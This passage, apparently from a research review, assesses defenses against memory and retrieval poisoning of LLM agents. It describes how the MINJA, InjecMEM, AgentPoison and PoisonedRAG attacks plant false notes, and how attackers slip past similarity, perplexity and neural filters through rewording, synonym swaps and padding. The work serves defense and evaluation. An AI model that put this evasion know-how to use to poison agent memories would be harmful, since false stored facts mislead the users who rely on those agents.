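A note aimed at one query raises the maximum, while a note moderately similar to many queries raises the mean. To set the threshold, MEMSAD scores a sample of clean notes in the same way. It then rejects any candidate that scores more than two standard deviations above the sample's mean score. With 20 stored queries, the check took 0.8 milliseconds per note.

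Suppose the clean notes have a mean score of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.07, which puts the threshold at 0.47. The table shows the scores of three notes against four recent queries. The first query is about what the user can eat at a restaurant.

| Note | Similarity to the four queries | Maximum | Mean | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user prefers quiet restaurants | 0.45, 0.25, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.355 | Accept |
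| The user has no food allergies (false) | 0.72, 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.535 | Reject |
| The user is allergic to peanuts (true) | 0.70, 0.28, 0.22, 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.520 | Reject |

The filter catches the false note, but it also rejects the true one, which is just as relevant to the question.

### Why evasion should cost retrieval

Gowda supports this design with the gradient coupling theorem, which is about attackers who try to evade it. If a detector's score always rises with the retrieval score, any small change to a note's embedding that lowers one also lowers the other.

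This direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Let $R(x)$ be the similarity between a note's embedding $x$ and the closest query in the history. Let the detector's score be $D(x) = g(R(x))$, where $g$ has a positive derivative. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla D = g'(R)\,\nabla R.$$

A small move $\delta$ changes $R$ by about $\delta\cdot\nabla R$ and $D$ by about $g'(R)\,\delta\cdot\nabla R$. Since $g'(R)$ is positive, the two changes have the same sign. This also holds for large moves, because $D$ is an increasing function of $R$ and so falls exactly when $R$ falls.

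Gowda also proves a converse, that if the detector's score does not always rise with the retrieval score $R$, some embedding has a higher $R$ but a lower detection score than another. An attacker can then move to that embedding, which raises the retrieval score and lowers the detection score.

The theorem covers a detector that uses only the maximum similarity, whereas MEMSAD's score also includes the mean. Gowda argues that the link still holds if the gradients of the maximum and the mean are not too strongly opposed. However, the proof shows only that the gradients of the combined score and the maximum form an acute angle, so some moves can still lower one score and raise the other.

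Suppose the attacker in the example rewords the false allergy note so that its similarities become 0.73, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. The maximum rises to 0.73, but the mean falls to 0.20 and the combined score to 0.465, just below the threshold. The note therefore passes the filter even though it matches the target query better than before.

### Outranking the competition

The theorem links two scores, but retrieval depends on rank, so a poisoned note can pass even a filter that uses only the maximum similarity and still be retrieved first. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.60, and the five clean notes closest to a query have similarities of 0.52, 0.47, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.38. A poisoned note at 0.72 ranks first but exceeds the threshold. If the attacker lowers its similarity to 0.53, both scores fall, as the theorem requires, but the note still ranks first and now passes the filter.

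A filter with no false positives accepts every clean note in the store, so no clean note's similarity to any query in the history is above the threshold. There is almost always a gap between the highest of these similarities and the threshold, and a poisoned note that scores within it can outrank the clean notes and still pass.

Gowda also gives a guarantee of detection, which holds only if the poisoned note beats the closest clean note by a set margin and the target query is already in the history. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who stays within the margin.

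In Gowda's test of an attacker who knows the filter, replacing some words with synonyms let 80% to 100% of poisoned entries evade it, depending on the attack, without reducing their retrieval. Gowda attributes this to words changing in discrete steps, while the theorem concerns continuous changes. But an increasing function links the two scores whether the changes are discrete or continuous. More likely, the similarity fell by about 0.01 to 0.02, just enough to get under the filter's threshold, and the entries still outranked their competitors.

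The guarantee also looks doubtful for the filter as deployed. After the substitutions, MINJA's entries had a margin of 0.13, above the 0.08 that the condition required, yet 80% of them evaded detection. The mean in MEMSAD's score could explain this, or 0.13 could be an average that many entries did not reach.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share a memory. Each record in the memory contains a past request and the agent's reasoning. The attacker's requests lead the agent to record false reasoning, for example by confusing one patient's data with another's, while the stored requests come to look ordinary. Across several agents, an average of 98.2% of attempts produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later requests about the targeted item led to the false reasoning.

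Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-records agent. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time. With six legitimate records already in the memory, two of them about the same patient, the rate fell to 6.67%. The experiment covered one question about one patient, and the agent compared texts by counting character edits instead of using embeddings. Still, it shows that the success of the same attack can depend on what else is stored.

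With Llama 3.1, the attack's success rate fell from 53% to zero even though the injection still worked almost every time. Correct examples in the context therefore also seem to help, apart from any effect on ranking.

More competition from harmless records weakens the attack more in some settings than in others. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records but stayed above 80% on another set and for a shopping agent. They suggest that requests in the first set were short and similar, so harmless records competed more closely with the poisoned ones.

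Useful memories in these agents also resemble queries, because the agents look for past requests similar to the current one and the most useful record may contain nearly the same request. If MEMSAD scored only the request in a new record, it would have to leave that request out of its history, or every new record would have a maximum similarity of 1. Dong and colleagues plotted the embeddings of malicious and harmless records and found them so mixed together that they considered simple similarity filters unworkable, though they did not measure such a filter's errors.

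### Detection in a synthetic memory

Gowda tested MEMSAD on MINJA, AgentPoison and InjecMEM. The InjecMEM attack (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single message with two parts: a broad description of a subject, which helps the memory retrieve the message for queries on that subject, and a short optimized command that makes the model give a fixed answer. In MemoryOS, a system that stores conversations, the search returned the poisoned entry for 61.4% of first queries on the subject and 35.4% of the first 50. When the entry was retrieved, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time.

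A perplexity filter could stop InjecMEM, but the highest threshold that removed all the poison, a perplexity of 40, also rejected 71.8% of clean entries. Tian and colleagues did not report how much poison a higher threshold would catch.

In Gowda's main test, on the synthetic memory of 1,000 notes, MEMSAD caught 4 of MINJA's 10 entries (40%) and 3 of InjecMEM's 15 (20%). It had no false positives in 20 trials of 1,000 clean notes each. If the entries were independent examples, the 95% confidence intervals for the true detection rates are 12% to 74% for MINJA and 4% to 48% for InjecMEM.

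Other tests in the same study produced different rates with the same rule of two standard deviations.

| Test, all with MiniLM | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: 1,000 notes, 10 MINJA and 15 InjecMEM entries | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Comparison of retrievers: 1,000 notes, 5 entries per attack | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Comparison of thresholds: 200 notes | 100% | 40% | 0% |
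| Synonym test, original wording: 1,000 notes | 100% | 20% | Not given |

Gowda attributes the differences for MINJA to the number of poisoned entries and the calibration. With five entries, each entry changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The size of the memory should not matter directly, because MEMSAD compares a note with queries, not other notes. The higher rates are therefore weak evidence that MEMSAD works better in a small memory.

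The last test's results also differed from those of the adaptive test. Synonyms lowered detection of MINJA's entries only from 100% to 80%, whereas 80% of them had escaped in the adaptive test, possibly because the adaptive attacker chose the substitutions that lowered the score most. MEMSAD caught 20% of InjecMEM's original entries and 0% after the substitutions. An extended filter, MEMSAD+, which also compares the frequencies of letter sequences with those in clean notes, caught 60% and 40%, but Gowda gives no false-positive rate for it.

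Detection of InjecMEM also depended on the retriever, ranging from 0% to 100% across six retrievers. With BGE-Large, MEMSAD caught 80% of InjecMEM's entries but rejected about 9% to 14% of clean notes. In the memory of 200 notes, making the filter stricter by lowering the threshold to one standard deviation above the mean raised detection of InjecMEM from 40% to 80%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from zero to 10%.

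MEMSAD ranked the entries better than its detection rates suggest, with an AUROC of 0.914 for MINJA and 0.816 for InjecMEM. Both were higher than the AUROCs for Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance. A related score that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation did better on MINJA (0.969) but worse on InjecMEM (0.698).

A filter based on similarity should at least miss the less dangerous entries, because a note far from every query is unlikely to be retrieved. In Gowda's main test, the search returned MINJA's entries for 14% of target queries and InjecMEM's for 7% when no filter was in use. But a note stays in memory, so even a low rate adds up. At 14% per query, the chance of at least one retrieval in 20 independent queries is

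$$1 - 0.86^{20} \approx 0.95.$$

A simulation of 20 agents with a shared memory measures the harm from missed entries more directly. Four of five MINJA-style entries passed MEMSAD, and poison reached 90% of the agents after 14 steps, as quickly as without a filter, though the agents stored 18 further poisoned entries instead of 23. A threshold of one standard deviation stopped the spread.

The poisoned notes in these tests also contained explicit commands, which made them easier to detect from their text than a plausible false statement with no command, such as a false allergy note. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge each note's text, caught all of the poisoned notes and rejected none of the 50 clean notes per attack. It took about 1.2 seconds per note, roughly a thousand times as long as MEMSAD.

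### Which queries the defender has seen

MEMSAD detected none of AgentPoison's entries under ordinary calibration, but it detected all of them, with no false positives, when Gowda calibrated it on queries that contained the trigger. This is because the attack places its entries close to triggered queries and away from normal ones. The entries' similarity to the target queries was about 0.45 without the trigger and 0.78 with it.

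To calibrate on triggered queries, the defender must already have seen the trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger could search the memory for it. In normal use, the query history would include a triggered query only after someone had sent one, and the first poisoned entry might already be stored by then. MEMSAD could then catch later poisoned entries, but it would have to rescan the memory to find the first.

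The calibration queries also have to resemble what users ask. Gowda set thresholds with four kinds of queries and measured how many clean notes exceeded them. The two columns come from the tests with AgentPoison and MINJA.

| Calibration queries | False positives: AgentPoison test | False positives: MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| From the same domain | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Half from the same domain | 37.0% | 37.0% |
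| Random | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| From another domain | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Suppose the defender calibrates a food assistant on questions about software. Clean notes about food have low similarity to those questions, perhaps averaging 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which sets the threshold at 0.25. The same notes might average 0.33 against the real questions about food, so most of them would be rejected. The AUROC for MINJA and InjecMEM stayed the same throughout, because the threshold does not affect how the notes rank.

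In this test, the false-positive rates were 9% and 14% even with queries from the right domain, compared with zero in the main test. Both tests used 1,000 notes and the same threshold rule, so the stated conditions do not explain the difference. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. The zero rate may therefore reflect unusually uniform synthetic notes, and a defender cannot rely on it elsewhere.

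Users' interests also change, so the defender has to decide how much history to keep. With $m$ queries, chance variation causes an error of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ in the threshold, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the typical score drifts by $\Delta$ at each step, old queries add an error of roughly $m\Delta$. The two are equal when

$$m = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

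If interests change eight times as fast, the best history is therefore a quarter as long. This calculation assumes slow, steady drift, so it does not cover a user who suddenly starts a new project. It also does not cover an attacker who influences the history. In a shared memory like the one MINJA targets, the attacker's own queries enter the history too, and Gowda acknowledges that the detection guarantee no longer holds if a malicious user shapes the history.

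### A perfect score that depends on watermarks

Gowda also combined MEMSAD with two other checks and reports that the combination caught every poisoned entry from all three attacks with no false positives. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the system adds to each legitimate entry when writing it, and the filter rejects entries without the pattern. The other compares each entry with 16 fixed queries.

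The perfect result depends on the watermark, which caught every poisoned entry by itself. The other two filters could have caught at most 47% of MINJA's entries without it, since MEMSAD caught 40% and the fixed queries 7%. Gowda credits MEMSAD with the perfect result on MINJA, arguing that MINJA bypasses the watermark, but this does not fit the detection rates in the main test. The false-positive rate of zero does not fit either, because the combination rejects a note if any of the three checks flags it, and the fixed queries alone rejected 1% of clean notes.

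Watermarking works only if the system can tell which entries are legitimate when it marks them. In MINJA, the agent itself writes the poisoned record, so software that marks everything the agent writes would mark that record too. The watermark would be more useful against someone who inserts text directly into the database.

### When the memory rewrites the note

Some memory systems weaken attacks by rewriting entries before any filter runs. In Gowda's tests, Mem0's rewriting left AgentPoison with no retrieval success and reduced MINJA's retrieval success rate from 14% to zero. InjecMEM's rate fell only from 7% to 5%, perhaps because a broad description of a subject survives rewording. Tian and colleagues designed InjecMEM for systems that store the original text and did not test it on systems that rewrite heavily.

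*MemPoison* reports a similar effect for the two older attacks with three agents. The table shows how often a poisoned entry ranked first for its target queries. The last row shows results for the study's own attack, which links the trigger to the payload in a form that rewriting tends to preserve.

| Attack | Text stored unchanged | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43% to 83% | 0% to 3% |
| MINJA | 6% to 45% | 6% to 17% |
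| *MemPoison*'s attack | 92% to 100% | 94% to 98% |

Rewriting can defeat AgentPoison because the model that extracts notes may drop the trigger as irrelevant, store it separately from the payload or change its wording. An attacker who plans for these changes can keep most of the attack's effectiveness. The same pattern appeared when a language model paraphrased both the notes and the queries. AgentPoison never had its intended effect on the agent's answer, while the study's own attack did for 77% to 89% of triggered queries.

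Neither study tested MEMSAD against this newer attack. Since the attack moves its entries away from ordinary notes, as AgentPoison does, a filter calibrated on ordinary queries would probably miss them.

The model that writes the memory can also refuse to store a harmful note. *MemPoison* tests Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant in which the same model answers questions and decides what to remember. Only 20% of attempts put the poison into memory with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 83% to 100% with six other models. With Claude, 12% of triggered queries produced the attacker's answer. When Claude only answered questions, using notes that a separate memory system had written, the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

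## What published detection scores do and do not show

Researchers measured most published detection rates on poisoned entries they generated with existing code or templates. These entries can share a feature unrelated to their harm that an attacker could easily leave out. A filter that detects this feature will do well in the test but may fail against a similar attack without it.

### The question at the start of the passage

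PoisonedRAG's released code adds such a feature. In the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever, the code puts the target question before the false text, but the released files contain only the false text. Kumar and Sahaym point out that researchers who run the code therefore test passages that contain the exact question, while those who take the passages straight from the files do not.

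They ran several filters on both forms of the Natural Questions passages, in a collection of 24,295 texts, changing only the question at the start. The DRS filter looks for shifts along directions in which clean embeddings barely vary.

| Filter | With question: poison missed | Clean rejected | AUROC | Without question: poison missed | Clean rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 0.953 | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.758 |
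| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 0.773 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.729 |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 0.539 | 93.0% | 16.4% | 0.450 |
| Search for the question | 0% | 2.5% | 1.000 | 88.2% | 2.3% | 0.718 |

RAGuard's decline is probably due to one of its three tests, which rejects texts that are too similar to the query. Copying the query into a text makes the text very similar to it.

The last row shows a reference detector that does little more than check whether a text contains the user's question. When the poisoned passages contained the question, this detector caught all of them and rejected fewer clean texts than RAGuard. RAGuard's good result on these passages therefore doesn't show that it can detect anything beyond a copied question.

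Leaving out the question reduced the share of poisoned passages that the retriever returned from 99% to 93% in this small collection, and Kumar and Sahaym expect a lower share in a corpus of millions. They also used Contriever to rank each question's five poisoned passages against the five best clean ones. The top five contained an average of 4.79 poisoned passages with the question and 2.40 without it. The lower figure is about the same share as Zou and colleagues found when they inserted the payload alone, which was still enough to change most answers.

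RAGuard's exact error rates are less certain than the change between them. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version of the filter and set its limits using at most 200 retrieved texts. Cheng and colleagues used a larger sample when they measured a miss rate of 3.8%.

Kumar and Sahaym also checked 21 published evaluations of defenses. Eight used poison that contained the target question. Five used poison without the question but with another giveaway, such as unusual length or a fragment repeated up to ten times. Two used poison with neither, and the publications on the remaining six gave too little detail to tell.

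### Poison of an unusual length

Length can reveal a poisoned passage as well as a copied question can. One of the 21 evaluations tested D-SCAN, a detector based on the answering model's attention. In that evaluation, the clean passages all had 100 words, while the poisoned ones typically had 119 to 162. Kumar and Sahaym found that word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999 on this data.

The study's own poisoned medical passages had a similar flaw. Their median length was 42 words, and each was shorter than at least 95% of the clean texts. A detector that only counted words made no errors. Four of the study's eight scoring systems also missed no poisoned passages, but this is weak evidence that they can recognize false medical claims.

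An attacker can remove this clue by padding the poison to a normal length, but padding with ordinary prose also dilutes the poison, which lowers perplexity. To separate the two effects, Kumar and Sahaym made a second version with the padding's words shuffled, which kept its length and vocabulary but destroyed its meaning. The table shows the share of poison that each filter missed. TrustRAG's first stage groups retrieved texts and removes those that are too alike. The last filter is a neural network that Kumar and Sahaym trained on features such as length and overlap with the query.

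| Filter | No padding | Clean prose | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Neural network | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

False-positive rates stayed about the same. The two filters that use perplexity failed only when the padding was fluent, so dilution explains their decline better than length does. The other two, a neural network and TrustRAG, failed with both kinds of padding. The neural network had learned to classify short texts as poisoned. TrustRAG may have failed because the padding made the poisoned passages less similar to each other.

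### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

With shuffled padding, the neural network missed almost all the poison but still had an AUROC of 0.953. This can happen if, for example, a filter rejects entries that score above 0.50, and almost all poisoned entries score below that threshold but higher than most clean entries.

| Entries | Scores | AUROC | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.32 | – | 0 of 5 |
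| Poison before padding | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| Poison after padding | 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 of 4 |

After padding, the poisoned entry still scores higher than the clean one in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. However, every poisoned entry now falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.34 would catch three of the four poisoned entries without rejecting any clean ones.

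A better threshold would have helped the neural network in the same way. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the network would have missed 32.1% of the padded poison instead of 98.6%. Retraining it without the length feature helped more, reducing the miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6% in a separate run.

RAGuard's failure on the passages without the question was more serious, because its ranking got much worse too. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have missed 79.6% of the poison.

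### The same perplexity filter in four collections

The GPT-2 filter missed every PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions but only 6.2% of the unpadded medical poison, where its AUROC was 0.993. The two tests differ in how the poison was made as well as in the corpus. A language model wrote the Natural Questions passages, whereas Kumar and Sahaym filled in templates to make the medical ones.

The financial and legal collections allow a fairer comparison with the medical one, because their poison also came from templates.

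| Collection | Origin of the poison | Missed at the filter's threshold | Missed at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 100% | 80.9% |
| Financial | Templates | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | Templates | 55.1% | 39.2% |
| Medical | Templates | 6.2% | 4.6% |

The miss rate ranged from 6% to 100% even among the three collections with template poison. Differences in the clean text probably matter a great deal, because the filter set its threshold from clean texts in each collection. They may not account for the whole range, since the poison also differed in subject. Financial documents are full of figures that GPT-2 predicts poorly, which would raise the threshold, while medical abstracts are more uniform prose.

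### False-positive rates that are missing or wrong

Kumar and Sahaym count 12 of the 21 evaluations as giving no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense used. Their table marks ten with a plain "no", so the count must also include two of three borderline cases. One of the three is DRS, whose developers reported only their target rate.

Kumar and Sahaym measured an average false-positive rate of 10.3% for DRS, against a target of 1%. The filter rejected 3.5% of clean texts in the medical collection, 9.4% in the financial one, 12.8% in the legal one and 15.4% on Natural Questions. It missed 70% to 85% of poisoned passages. On Natural Questions it caught 14.6% of poisoned passages and rejected 15.4% of clean ones, so it did no better than rejecting texts at random.

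A miss rate can be misleading without the false-positive rate. In an earlier draft of the same study, DRS had a miss rate near zero, but Kumar and Sahaym later found that they had fitted it on 199 texts, too few for embeddings with 384 dimensions, and that it was rejecting between 52% and 98.5% of clean texts. The corrected version uses up to 1,000 texts, half of them to find the directions in which clean texts barely vary. That is still not many for 384 dimensions, so a larger clean sample might improve the results.

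They tested only one retriever on four collections, with 40 questions for each. They also proposed using the two giveaways (copied questions and unusual length) to predict which tests would produce near-perfect scores. This worked for whole collections, but for individual combinations of collection, attack and filter, the prediction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases.

### Thirteen attacks against the same two filters

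*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defenses under the same conditions. The defenses included a perplexity filter that used Llama 2 and a filter on vector length. The table shows the share of target questions for which each attack produced its intended answer with no filter, with the perplexity filter and with the length filter. The last two attacks in the table are meant to make the model decline to answer.

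| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, prose | 62%, 60%, 61% | 81%, 83%, 82% | 81%, 81%, 80% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimized | 64%, 63%, 64% | 79%, 79%, 80% | 78%, 76%, 76% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89%, 90%, 90% | 100%, 98%, 100% | 76%, 56%, 76% |
| Optimized refusal text | 59%, 63%, 63% | 69%, 51%, 68% | 35%, 18%, 34% |
| AgentPoison, adapted | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 57%, 100% | 100%, 40%, 99% |

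On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the perplexity filter weakened both refusal attacks, but it had no useful effect on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that texts from many sources vary too much for one threshold to work.

The benchmark's filter probably failed against optimized PoisonedRAG passages because its threshold was lenient. The Llama 2 filter in the earlier traceback study caught all of these passages on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, but it also rejected more than 70% of clean texts, while the benchmark's filter rejected no clean texts.

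The length filter had almost no effect on any attack in the table. However, the benchmark ranked texts by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it did not test the filter's intended use. Phantom, an attack that uses a trigger word, never succeeded on Natural Questions under cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time under the dot product. Zhang and colleagues did not report how the length filter performed under the dot product.

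The reported error rates for the two filters need more caution than the attack success rates. Both filters have a miss rate of zero for Phantom on Natural Questions, but only because the retriever returned none of Phantom's poisoned entries. The perplexity filter also has a miss rate of zero for the CorruptRAG template, yet the attack still changed 90% of answers. These two figures cannot both be right.

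The false-positive rates often come from tests on very few clean texts. Against PoisonedRAG's prose, the perplexity filter missed every poisoned passage, rejected no clean ones and classified 4% of passages correctly. Clean passages must therefore have made up only 4% of those tested, or about 20 of 500. A filter that rejects none of 20 independent clean texts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

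Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question to Natural Questions, each beginning with the question. When the retriever returned no poisoned passages, TrustRAG rejected 26% of clean passages in the original collection and 100% in the expanded one. TrustRAG removes texts that are similar to one another, and the added texts were similar, as poisoned passages often are.

The added texts also made poisoning much less effective. PoisonedRAG's prose changed 11% of answers in the expanded collection, down from 62%. With 30 additional correct texts per question, it changed 3%.

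### The same attack subjects in two kinds of corpus

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested poisoned documents about subjects such as bypassing a login in two collections, one of 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum and one of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attack used pairs of documents, one to create a link to the subject and one to carry the payload. The table gives each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of poison it caught with the share of its alarms that were true, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

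| What the detector looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents often retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval mainly for sensitive queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

All four detectors did worse on the forum. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are unusual in an encyclopedia but common in discussions of computer security. The last detector was the least affected, since it compares how often a document appears for sensitive and for harmless queries. A defender has to decide in advance which queries are sensitive to use it.

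Thornton describes these detection results as exploratory, and they probably come from very few poisoned documents. The published detection rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six such documents. The rare-word result for the forum also conflicts with another reported result, in which the detector catches two thirds of the poisoned documents at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That rate would mean about 68 false alarms. If the detector caught four of six poisoned documents, its F1 score would be about 0.10, ten times the best score in the table.

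The comparison does not show that poison is generally easier to find in an encyclopedia. Documents about bypassing logins are out of place among Wikipedia articles, as Xian and colleagues' general-knowledge passages were in a medical collection. A biography with a false date would fit in far better.

### What a convincing test would report

The clean texts in a test should match the poison in length and subject, and some should share its form, such as help pages that repeat a user's question or genuine corrections of outdated facts. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that they never tested whether a filter can separate poison from a legitimate correction. Researchers should also run the simplest detectors on the same data, such as a word count and a search for the user's question within each text. If one of these does as well as the filter, the test gives no reason to prefer the filter.

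Researchers should choose the threshold before the test, using a separate set of clean texts, and then report both error rates with the number of texts used to measure each. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter's false-positive rate is below 1% requires about 300 independent clean texts, none of them flagged. An AUROC is also useful because it shows whether a different threshold could correct a failure.

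The test also needs an attacker who knows about the filter, because that knowledge can change the result. In Thornton's main experiment, adding a word-matching search to the embedding search reduced the share of attacks in which both documents reached the top five from 38% to zero. In a second experiment, the attacker optimized for both searches, and both documents were retrieved in all 25 trials. That experiment used only 2,000 documents, which made retrieval easier, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the zero rate clearly did not hold for an attacker who knew about the word-matching search.

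Kumar and Sahaym tried something similar against their own neural network filter. Their simulated attacker changed only the target fact in real passages, then replaced words, checking up to 500 times whether the passage would get through the filter. The filter's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%, and the retriever still returned 87% of the passages. RAGuard missed 89.7% of the same passages, up from 16.2% before the edits, although the attacker had not tuned the passages against RAGuard. Part of RAGuard's increase may come from the loss of the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym describe the starting passages as having no question, but the low initial miss rate and a retrieval rate of 99% match their earlier results for passages that had one.

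To succeed, an attack that evades a filter must also keep its payload and remain retrievable. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from their poisoned medical passages and padded the passages to a normal length, their neural network missed every one that the retriever returned. But the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages, so the 100% miss rate greatly overstates the danger.
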